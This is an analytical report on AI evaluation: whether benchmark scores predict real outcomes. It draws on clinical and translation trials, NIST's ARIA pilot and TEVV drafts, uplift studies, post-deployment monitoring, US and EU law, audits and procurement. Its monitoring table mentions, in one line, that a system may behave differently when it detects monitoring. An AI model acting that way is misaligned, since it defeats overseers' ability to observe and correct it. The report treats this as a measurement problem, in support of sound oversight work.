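Participants in the trial were imagining an illness, and somebody in real pain might describe their symptoms better or try harder. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. The gap was at least 60 percentage points for naming conditions but only about 12 for choosing an action, where the models alone had not done very well either.

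### Trials in which good scores held up

Test results were a much better guide in Swedish breast screening. In 2019, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues compared an AI system with 101 radiologists on more than 2,600 existing mammograms. They measured how well each separated cancers from other cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The system scored 0.840 and the average radiologist 0.814.

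A randomised trial called MASAI later tested a newer version of the same product on about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the lighter workload did not lead to many more missed cancers.

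The 2019 score supported the claim that the software could sort scans about as well as a radiologist, and that claim held up in use, although the score did not predict any of these figures exactly. The conditions were favourable because the trial used the same kind of image as the test, and a trained person following a fixed procedure made the final decision.

Testing whether higher scores generally go with better outcomes requires a trial of more than one product. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professional translators 1,800 tasks and access to one of 13 language models or to none. For each tenfold increase in the computing used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and received somewhat better grades. Models trained with more computing usually do better on ability benchmarks, so the result is indirect evidence that those benchmarks rank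 models usefully for this work.

Radiologists and translators can often recognise a bad suggestion, while a person with an unfamiliar illness usually can't. Scores may therefore be better predictors when users can check the output, although three studies are too few to establish this. If so, the agency's 0.6% is more informative about a chatbot that caseworkers consult than about one that residents use alone.

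### NIST's ARIA pilot

Randomised trials need many participants and a clear outcome. In its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, NIST has been developing a method that combines smaller tests with people's judgements. "A single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient," Mark Przybocki, a division chief at the agency, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

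Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. All seven used language models, and each took on one or more of three tasks. As NIST (2025) explains in the pilot's instructions for testers, each task stands in for a more serious risk:

- **TV Spoilers:** the application discusses a series without giving away the plot, which stands in for protecting private, proprietary or dangerous information.
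- **Meal Planner:** it suggests meals that suit the user's diet, which stands in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias.
- **Pathfinder:** it helps to plan a trip, which stands in for the risk that a model confidently states something false.

Each application in the pilot went through three levels of testing. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes model testing as a way to confirm claimed capabilities. Testers did this with a short fixed script, such as eight messages to the meal planner about a barbecue. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for something they might want, such as a meal that fitted their own diet, and continued until they felt they had what they needed.

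An application could break its rules either by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content, so it could not pass by refusing everything.

### How the CoRIx tree combines judgements

Seven trained annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations, recording, for example, whether a risk was present and whether the answer was useful. The human testers filled in questionnaires. Field testers rated the accuracy and completeness of the information and said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

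NIST combined these judgements in a measurement tree called the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. It converts the answers to risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score is worse, and merges them in stages. In the Pathfinder example, the annotators' field-test answers scored 3.06 and the testers' own answers 1.67. The field-test score is their average, 2.36. The application scored 0.72 in model testing and 2.88 in red teaming. Its overall score for validity and reliability is 2.88, the highest of the three. The overall score is also the highest of the three in the other two published examples.

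| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Field testing, shared questions only | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.13 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 2.88 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 2.84 | 6.30 |

The "shared questions" column averages NIST's figures for the five questions that annotators answered in both model testing and field testing, so it is the fairest comparison with the first column. NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because they did different tasks.

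The fixed script was a poor guide to field use in two of the three examples. It made the trip planner look safer than it was with ordinary users, and the meal planner look much riskier. The meal planner may have looked riskier because the barbecue script contains many difficult requests. The script includes hamburgers for a vegetarian, a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for meat "the more raw, the better". People planning their own dinners may have made fewer difficult requests.

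Using the highest of the three scores prevents a good result at one level from hiding a bad one at another, but combining scores at the stages below can still hide much of the detail. Field testers' answers about the TV application produced risk scores of 5.00 each for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, 1.67 for accuracy and 0 for spoilers. Their combined perception score was 5.00, apparently because NIST used the median, and this raised the overall score to 4.29. A reader who saw only the overall score might worry about leaks, when the testers' main complaint was that the application wasn't very useful. The best argument for publishing the whole tree is that it lets readers find this out.

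### What the pilot can support

NIST concludes that the pilot showed how to combine the three kinds of test with experts' and testers' judgements. The pilot is weak evidence about the applications themselves, partly because NIST is still working on how to calculate the uncertainty in CoRIx scores. Annotators also had difficulty judging violations. Before calibration, they recorded 185 rule violations, 445 cases without one and 111 in which they could not tell. The calibrated results contain 49 violations and 218 cases without one. Violations made up 29% of the definite answers before calibration and 18% afterwards. If the two sets cover similar conversations, the violation rate depends heavily on how annotators interpret the rules.

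NIST matched the questions to the concept of validity only after testing, and plans to do this earlier in the future. It says the field tests took place in "pseudo-real world conditions". The spoilers in the pilot harmed nobody, and the pilot did not test whether an application that withholds spoilers would also protect medical records.

ARIA's lead at the time told AFCEA, an American association for military communications specialists, that ARIA was a research programme "not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes". A supplier that presented a CoRIx score as NIST approval would be misusing the score.

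The testers' opinions need particular care because people can misjudge how much a system helped them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI but thought it had made them about 20% faster. The AI tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones, but the gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured times is a good reason to record outcomes as well as satisfaction.

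### The TEVV-Athlon draft

The TEVV-Athlon framework, which NIST published as a draft in August 2026, is a more general method that organisations can adapt to their own systems. It has four stages, and organisations choose tests based on their objectives.

The result is an assessment that NIST calls a TEVV-Athlon, by analogy with an athletic contest made up of several events. Events and Tools produce data on Blocks, and the Blocks relate to the concepts that the organisation wants to measure. In the agency's case, the work might go like this:

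1. The agency states its objective, which is that residents should not lose money because of the chatbot's advice.
2. It chooses the concepts that matter for this objective, such as correct advice and residents' understanding of it.
3. It divides each concept into Blocks. For understanding, these could be whether residents can repeat the deadline they were given and whether they know which documents to send.
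4. It picks Events that could produce data on each Block, such as a session in which 100 residents use the chatbot with invented circumstances.
5. It picks Tools to record the results, such as a short quiz and a marking guide for the experts.

These five steps are an illustration and do not correspond to NIST's four stages. They show why the agency's existing test is too narrow. Its 500 questions measure whether the advice is correct, but not whether people understand it. NIST's draft includes its own worked example and practical guidance, and the comment period closed on 6 October.

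The framework's flexibility is also a weakness because an organisation could choose only Events that its product is likely to pass. Marks (2026) warns in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that completing a process is different from understanding the evaluation. The Playbook's advice to record rejected metrics would also help here.

### Measuring uplift

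Uplift is the difference a system makes to what people can do:

uplift = average result with the system − average result without it

A benchmark score leaves out the second term, which is how well people do without the model. Suppose 80% of residents complete a claim correctly whether they use the chatbot or the agency's website. The chatbot then provides no uplift over the website, however accurate its answers are. For dangerous tasks, uplift is a better measure of risk than the model's ability, because a model adds little danger if it only tells people what they could have found anyway.

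NIST's draft on practices for evaluating uplift, SP 2400-801 of 24 November 2026, extends the centre's guidance to this comparison. The earlier benchmark draft covers automated tests of models, while an uplift study needs people and a comparison group. The uplift draft's practices are voluntary and could change before the final version, so an organisation cannot yet claim to follow a settled NIST method for uplift.

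A laboratory trial shows how hard such studies are. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to use the internet with or without language models. For eight weeks, they attempted laboratory tasks that model part of the work of making a virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them.

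The models had done very well on written biology tests, so this surprisingly poor result is useful evidence against treating such scores as a direct measure of danger. But because so few people in either group succeeded, the result is roughly consistent with the models nearly doubling the completion rate. People with language models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial therefore cannot rule out meaningful uplift, and it covers only models from mid-2025.

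Larger trials would help, but researchers need nearly 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60%. The model may also be out of date before they finish. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about such problems with 16 people who run uplift studies. The solutions it describes include shared task libraries, as well as testing systems that record the exact version of everything the researchers used.

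The comparison group can also bias the results. When METR repeated its study of programmers, some of them withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the study would underestimate its benefit. Tests of dangerous uplift have a similar problem when people in the control group secretly use a chatbot, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups.

### Monitoring a system in use

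Monitoring means observing real users over a longer period, usually without a comparison group. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops with specialists and a review of 87 papers to identify what makes monitoring difficult. It divides monitoring into six categories, which the table applies to the benefits chatbot.

| Category | What the agency might watch | A difficulty that specialists or papers reported |
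|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether errors increase after benefit rates change | The right answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available |
| Operational | Whether the service stays fast and available | The records are scattered across several systems |
| Human factors | Whether residents understand the advice | People ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones reply |
| Security | Whether anyone attacks or misuses the chatbot | A system may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
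| Compliance | Whether it follows current law and policy | The rules keep changing and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether one group of claimants loses out | The harm may be spread over thousands of people and invisible in each case |

The functionality problem is probably the hardest for the agency because real conversations, unlike its test questions, don't come with an answer key. A caseworker has to find out the resident's circumstances and work out the correct advice before anyone can tell whether the chatbot was wrong.

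No single organisation has all the information it would need to monitor a deployed model. The company that built the model may not know that a benefits agency uses it, and the agency cannot inspect the model. They could share records, but the records include conversations that contain personal data, and privacy promises or trade secrets may prevent sharing. Workshop participants also pointed out that the stakes depend on who the users are, for example children or doctors. Finding this out means collecting more information about them.

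Cost and convenience affect what organisations monitor. Participants mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are easy to get. The agency's software can report response times every minute for almost nothing, so managers may receive a detailed chart of response times but no figures on wrongly missed payments.

The report documents problems and leaves the methods for later work. Two reviewers sorted the comments and excerpts into categories, so the results show what practitioners worry about, but they don't measure how often each problem occurs. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject.

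### Checking whether the score predicted anything

After release, the agency can check its test score at little expense by having the same experts mark a random sample of 500 real conversations by the same rules. Suppose they find 15 serious errors, or 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 4.9%. The rate predicted from the test was 0.6%, and a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

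The experts can then look for the cause by rewriting the 15 failed conversations as clear, complete questions. If the chatbot answers 12 of them correctly, the problem is mainly how it handles incomplete information, as in the Oxford trial. If it fails most of them again, the original test questions probably left out some subjects. The agency should add the failures to its next test and keep the old questions for comparing versions.

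One check of this kind shows whether the score was accurate for one version. To find out whether better scores lead to better service, the agency needs field results from several versions. But it releases only chatbots with a measured error rate below 1%, so it never learns how the others would have performed, just as an employer that hires only people with high test scores never learns how the other applicants would have done. Among the released chatbots, most differences in score will be noise, so the scores may not correlate with field results at all. The test could still be very good at rejecting terrible chatbots, but the agency's field data would never show it.

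Outsiders have even less evidence than developers about how scores relate to field results, because developers usually publish scores before release and rarely publish comparable results from the field. The few trials with both kinds of data do not justify a general figure for how well scores predict outcomes.

### Late, rare and unreported harms

Field evidence becomes available only after people have relied on the system. If a chatbot wrongly tells a resident that there is no right of appeal, the resident may learn the truth months later, or never. When harms would be irreversible, waiting for field data is unacceptable, and tests before release are worth having even if they predict imperfectly. An organisation can put fewer people at risk by starting with a few hundred users, but a small release will also reveal fewer problems.

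Rare harms can stay unseen for a long time. Suppose the chatbot causes a household to lose its home once in every 100,000 answers. At 40,000 answers a month, there is about a one in three chance of at least one such case in any month. But experts who review a random 1,000 answers a month will find one only about every eight years, so a year without a known case is weak evidence that the risk is low. Reviewing more conversations about eviction would help find such cases sooner.

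Incident counts have a different weakness because most depend on somebody noticing and reporting a problem. Rao and colleagues heard that organisations have little incentive to report, that people do not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, and that incident monitoring relies heavily on news coverage. Public incident databases also use different criteria. If reports about the benefits chatbot double, the chatbot may have become worse, or the agency may have made the complaints form easier to find.

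Two independent sources allow a rough estimate of what is missing. Ecologists use this method to count animals. Suppose complaints to the agency reveal 10 serious errors in a month, a local advice charity finds 8, and 2 errors are on both lists. The agency's complaints caught 2 of the charity's 8 cases, or a quarter, so the total may be about 40:

10 × 8 / 2 = 40

The agency and the charity together know of only 16. The estimate is very uncertain because the overlap is just 2. It will also be too low if the residents who complain tend to be the same ones who visit charities, as seems likely. But it is a better starting point than assuming there are only 16.

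NIST is working on better reporting. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the findings of a May meeting with more than 400 participants. Areas for future work include collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and settling which duties belong to developers, deployers and users. Until the agency and its supplier agree on their duties, each may assume that the other is counting incidents.

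## What laws, auditors and supervisors can do with scores

The NIST framework is voluntary, but lawmakers and regulators can attach consequences to following it. A state can offer a legal defence to companies that follow a recognised framework, a finance ministry can turn the framework into a list of controls for banks, and government buyers can write it into contracts. Some of these rules reward a process, such as testing a system and recording the findings, while others require a result, such as an error rate below a set limit. Nearly all the American rules described here are about process, so a company with poor scores can often comply with them.

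### The defence in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with certain aims, such as inciting self-harm or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. Under the statute, a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group, is not enough by itself to prove an intent to discriminate. A gap in error rates between groups would therefore be only part of the evidence in a discrimination case.

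Tests matter more to the defence. A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred
- through testing, including red-team testing
- by following guidelines from state agencies
- through an internal review, if it also substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework

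The Profile is a companion to the AI RMF for systems that produce text, images and similar content. The fourth route requires a company to follow the Profile and also to find the violation. A company that finds the violation by testing does not need to follow a framework.

A bad score helps a company under this defence because it documents the discovery of a violation, which a file of passed tests would not do. The defence therefore gives companies a reason to look for problems, unlike the usual practice of reporting passes. It does not set a deadline for fixing what the company finds, but a separate provision prevents the attorney general from suing if the company corrects the violation, documents the correction and changes its policies within 60 days of a notice. Otherwise, a violation that cannot be corrected carries a penalty of between $80,000 and $200,000.

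The Texas statute refers to the "most recent version" of the Profile, so NIST could change the conditions of the defence by revising the Profile. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand any metrics the company uses to evaluate its system, along with the system's known limitations. But each company chooses its own metrics, so two companies' answers may not be comparable.

### Colorado's repeal

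Colorado's 2024 law gave the framework a larger role. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), companies had to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law presumed they had done so if they completed steps such as impact assessments and annual reviews. They also had a defence if they complied with a designated risk framework, such as the NIST AI RMF, and took specified measures to discover and correct violations.

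The legislature replaced the law before companies had to comply with it. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law has no defence based on NIST's framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the legislature also removed the duty of care, so companies have less to defend themselves against. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objects that the legislature also removed many important safety and testing requirements.

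The law's remaining duties are mostly to inform. They apply to automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, public benefits and similar matters. Developers must tell the organisations that use such a tool about its known limitations and risks, and about any update likely to affect its performance in its intended use. The benefits chatbot only answers questions, so the law probably wouldn't cover it as long as nobody markets it for eligibility decisions and its usage policy forbids that use.

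Under Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws, the outcome of a decision matters more. If an automated decision unlawfully discriminates against someone, a court can divide the fault between the developer and the deployer, and complying with the 2026 law is no defence. A good average score on a bias benchmark would not make the decision lawful.

### Banks and the 230 control objectives

The US Treasury released a version of the NIST framework for financial firms on 19 February 2026, which more than a hundred institutions helped develop. Cloud Security Alliance's *NIST AI Consortium* (2026) reports that this version translates the four NIST functions into 230 control objectives in areas such as data, validation, monitoring and suppliers. A control objective states what a safeguard should achieve, such as having someone independent review a model before use.

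A list like this helps an examiner find what is missing, but it mainly documents process. It can also be turned into a new kind of score. A bank that reports meeting 225 of the 230 objectives would score 98%, even if the five it missed were the ones about validating its lending model.

Banking supervisors have their own guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from faulty models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced a new version on 17 April in *Model Risk Management* (2026). It issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replacing guidance from 2011. The new guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets and covers validation and "outcomes analyses", which compare a model's outputs with what later happened. Supervisors do ask about results here, because a bank that predicted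 defaults on 2% of a group of loans can eventually count the defaults.

The SR 26-2 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so it does not cover a bank's chatbot. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG notes that they may criticise a bank when weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, but it was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

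### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest AI models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous abilities. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

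The legislature defined catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It left developers to decide what probability of such an incident is too high and what test result would indicate that probability. But the state can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework or for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a threshold the developer chose becomes binding once published. The developer can still change the threshold if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

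New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced this requirement about results with duties closer to California's.

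Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

Auditors may start work sooner under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. According to Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies might reasonably write contracts that allow for the standards to be added.

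### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closer to regulating the evaluation itself. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help authorities decide who is eligible for benefits, must test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. They must also judge the remaining risk acceptable and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Where appropriate, the instructions must describe how the system performs for the specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used.

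A provider that chose its threshold after seeing the score would break this rule, whereas under the NIST framework it would only be going against the framework's intent. But the Act does not set the threshold, and for most high-risk uses the provider assesses its own conformity. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of the high-risk duties, so a company should check which dates apply to it.

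Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have separate duties to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art standardised methods, including adversarial tests, and to document those tests. Well-known benchmarks alone would not be enough, because the six that Prandi and colleagues examined had no questions about some of the risks in the EU's code of practice. The Commission can also evaluate these models itself and demand the access it needs.

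### What a regulator still needs

Suppose the benefits agency sends a regulator only its score of 0.6% and its 1% limit. The table lists what else the regulator would need to know and the rules that come closest to supplying that information.

| What the regulator needs | What the 0.6% leaves open | A rule that helps |
|---|---|---|
| A stated claim | Whether the agency means these 500 questions, all questions from residents, or safety in general | The EU's requirement to test for an intended purpose |
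| A justified threshold | Why the limit is 1%, when the agency's own tolerance implies 0.15% | The EU's requirement to set thresholds before the test |
| Comparability between firms | Whether another supplier's 0.6% used similar questions and the same definition of a serious error | None of the state laws above |
| Results by affected group | Whether all 3 errors affected people writing in their second language | The EU's rule on instructions, where appropriate |
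| Evidence on rare, severe harms | Whether the chatbot will eventually cost someone their home | Incident reports in California and New York, for frontier models |
| Access to verify | Whether the experts marked the answers correctly | The Commission's power to test general-purpose models |
| A duty to update | Whether residents are using the version that the experts tested | Colorado's notice of material updates, for tools that influence decisions |

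Comparability has the weakest support in law, and NIST's own work supports it unevenly. Tests that organisations build under NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft suit their own uses but are hard to compare with other organisations' tests. NIST's AITE programme makes comparison easy but covers only a few tasks. A regulator could ask for both a short common test for comparison and a longer test that fits the particular use.

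### Auditing a process and verifying a result

An auditor of the agency's process reads documents and interviews staff. The auditor might check that the agency wrote down its 1% limit before the test, that the experts who marked the answers did not work for the supplier, and that somebody is responsible for retesting after updates. The agency could pass all of these checks even if its score were wrong.

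To verify the result, the auditor has to repeat some of the measurement. Suppose the experts wrongly accepted 10 of the 497 answers they passed, so the true count of serious errors is 13 of 500, or 2.6%. An auditor who re-marks 100 of those 497 answers at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. This check would take perhaps a few days, and it would be a good condition for accepting any score that relies on the judgement of experts or automated graders.

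Re-marking checks only whether the experts graded those answers correctly. The auditor would need to draw new questions from the helpline records to find out whether the 500 were representative, and to examine real conversations to find out whether residents benefit. Each step takes more work than the one before and tests more of the agency's claim.

Repeating the measurement can also miss things that a process audit finds. If the supplier failed four tests and submitted the fifth, its answers might be marked correctly, and only the records of the earlier attempts would reveal the selection. An auditor therefore needs to repeat the measurement and audit the process, and a certificate should state which of these the auditor did.

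What an auditor can verify depends on its access. To audit a frontier model, it may need the transcripts, a version of the model without safeguards and a large computing budget. METR could check Anthropic's estimate of its own research speed-up only because METR had seen unpublished figures.

Outsiders may not know what a company was tested on. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement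 that followed a lawsuit. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but withholding the metrics and the procedure is harder to justify, because without them the public would learn almost nothing from a company's statement that it passed.

### The civil rights coalition's request

On 31 March 2026, 18 civil rights and civil society groups replied jointly to NIST's request for comments on its draft guidance for automated benchmarks. Their letter, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA)'s *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), draws on a trial in which NFHA applied the draft to language models recommending homes to buyers. NFHA was looking for racial bias and "steering", which means directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race.

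NFHA found that the most important decisions came at the beginning, when the evaluators chose what to measure. A well-run evaluation could miss the worst harms if nobody had planned to look for discrimination. People reading the raw data also found invented facts and faults in the prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. The test used another company's model as the judge, so it could stop working if that company withdrew the model.

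The coalition asked NIST to recommend two tests for high-stakes uses. A test for disparate treatment compares a system's outputs when only a protected characteristic changes, for example when two buyers have the same income and preferences but different races. A test for disparate impact compares outcomes across groups, even if the system never receives information about race. The coalition also wanted results for each protected class, monitoring after deployment, and advice on what to do when an evaluation reveals harm.

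Requests for results by group are reasonable, but meeting them takes far more data. If the benefits agency divided its 500 questions equally among ten groups, each group would have 50. Even with no serious errors in a group, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be nearly 6%. Showing a rate below 1% in every group would take about 3,000 questions without a serious error. Disparate-treatment tests take less work because the agency can reuse each question with a different name or background and compare the answers directly. These tests would not detect harm caused by differences in how groups actually write.

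Several of the coalition's requests use the word "require", although NIST's guidance is voluntary. NIST could make these tests standard practice, but only a law, a regulator or a contract could make them compulsory.

### Industry's case for flexible testing

TechNet (2025), an association of technology company executives, commented on a different document, NIST's plan for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). TechNet praised NIST for planning an overarching framework "rather than mandating prescriptive TEVV methods", and asked for flexibility as AI abilities and risks change.

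There is a good argument for this flexibility. If lawmakers had required every developer to report accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, companies would now be legally required to publish a number that partly reflects reasoning ability. Banking regulators similarly say in their model risk guidance that a practice suitable for one bank may be unsuitable for another. But flexibility also lets a company report whichever bias benchmark its model does best on.

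TechNet's detailed requests were stricter than its opening suggests. It wanted adversarial testing moved from an appendix to the core of the standard, and it wanted continuous monitoring after deployment. It also proposed a severity scale for AI failures, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use to rate software flaws. It asked for a library of precisely defined metrics so that buyers and regulators could compare results between companies. Companies would choose metrics to suit their own context and risk tolerance, so the library would help comparison only when they chose the same ones.

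TechNet and the coalition agree on much of what good testing involves, including adversarial tests and monitoring. They disagree more about how much of it should be compulsory. A rule could combine both positions by letting the company choose its test method but requiring it to publish its claim, its reasons for the threshold, every metric it tried and the results by group. That would limit selective reporting without tying the law to a benchmark that may soon be out of date.

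### The "zero draft" and certification

A zero draft is a preliminary standard that NIST prepares with public comments and then submits to a standards organisation. NIST aims to speed up the usual process and involve more people. It publishes an outline, then a full draft, which it revises before submission.

NIST took comments on the outline of the TEVV draft until September 2025, and its project page still listed the draft only as an outline on 30 July 2026. The other draft in the pilot, on public documentation for models and data sets, reached a full public version that month.

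NIST's outline *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) treats testing as one of many evaluation methods, one that requires a specified, repeatable procedure for measuring something definite. NIST warns that some objectives cannot be turned into testable criteria, that results apply only for a limited time, and that many findings will be probabilistic. It wants reports to state what the evaluators could not measure, how uncertain the results are and why they made their choices. In one of its examples, an organisation tests only a model's security but calls the result "system security", although the system also includes the infrastructure around the model.

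NIST plans to submit the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. If the committee proposes it and the international subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, accepts it, the draft will go through the usual negotiations. NIST would then have no more influence than any other contributor, so the final standard could differ considerably from the draft.

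A published standard could lead to conformity assessment, in which an assessor checks whether a product or organisation meets the standard's requirements. That would need requirements specific enough to check, competent assessors, and a regulator or buyer who wants the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance expects zero drafts to influence auditors and regulators even before formal adoption, as NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework eventually did. This is plausible, but the alliance runs its own assurance programme and would benefit if it happened.

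The alliance also expects the TEVV drafts to cover specific metrics and test protocols. This conflicts with NIST's outline, which describes a high-level framework without detailed technical methods because the field is changing too quickly. A certificate based on such a standard would probably show that the organisation followed a process of setting objectives, choosing suitable methods and documenting the limits of its results. It could not confirm that 0.6% is correct or low enough.

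A supplier's certificate for a general chatbot also could not validate it for advice on housing benefit, because validation is always for a particular use. The agency would still have to validate the chatbot for that use itself, or give an assessor enough access to its helpline records and caseworkers to do so.

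## What buyers can learn from a supplier's scores

The agency has to choose a chatbot before it can validate it for its own use, and at that stage it may have little more than the suppliers' scores. Suppose one supplier's brochure advertises "passed safety evaluation, 98.7%". The supplier chose the test and probably ran it on a language model alone, but the agency would use that model with a rulebook, instructions and a filter. The supplier could also replace the model a month after the sale.

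Each addition to a model can change the result. A filter might block half of the model's harmful replies, while an instruction to keep answers short might remove a warning about a deadline. Often one company trains the model, another builds the chatbot around it, and the buyer adds its own documents, so the model developer's score covers neither the chatbot nor the documents.

Suppliers also retire models. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) gives the example of a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire this version on 30 November. A customer whose chatbot ran on it had 61 days to move to another model, and the customer's test results for the old chatbot did not apply to the new one.

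NIST addresses these gaps in three parts of the AI RMF. Under GOVERN 6, an organisation has policies for the risks of third-party software and data, and plans for what to do if a high-risk third-party system fails. Under MANAGE 3, it monitors third-party components, including pre-trained models. Under MANAGE 1.4, it documents the residual risks to end users and to organisations that acquire its system. A supplier that claims to follow the framework should therefore have a record of these residual risks, and a buyer can ask for it. The 98.7% score can't replace that record because it doesn't show what happened in the other 1.3% of cases.

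### How the US government evaluates before buying

The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides purchasing and shared services for the federal government, runs a platform called USAi. GSA describes it as a place where government staff can explore AI models before deciding what to buy.

In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with NIST's evaluation centre, then called CAISI. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the centre will help agencies evaluate performance, security and functionality in the work their staff do, and will provide tools for measuring performance after deployment. GSA adds that the centre will help it select and interpret benchmarks, and the two will write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

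The agreement could solve part of the buyer's problem, because the government would choose the test and agencies could share the cost. But a model on USAi is not the finished product that an agency will give to the public, and neither announcement sets a passing score.

### What federal contracts require

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued two memos on AI in April 2025. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) explains that agencies must test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before deployment and monitor it afterwards. Contracts must allow regular independent evaluation and must not stop an agency from sharing the supplier's test procedures and results internally.

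A third memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), concerns truthfulness and political neutrality in language models. It requires agencies to ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. Model cards often include benchmark scores. An agency that wants more can ask for the supplier's own bias results and methods. It can also ask a reseller what filters, instructions or extra training the reseller has added, which would help the agency see how the product differs from the model.

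*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the December memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves. The criticism seems fair, since much of what agencies must request is material the developer has already written for all its customers. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

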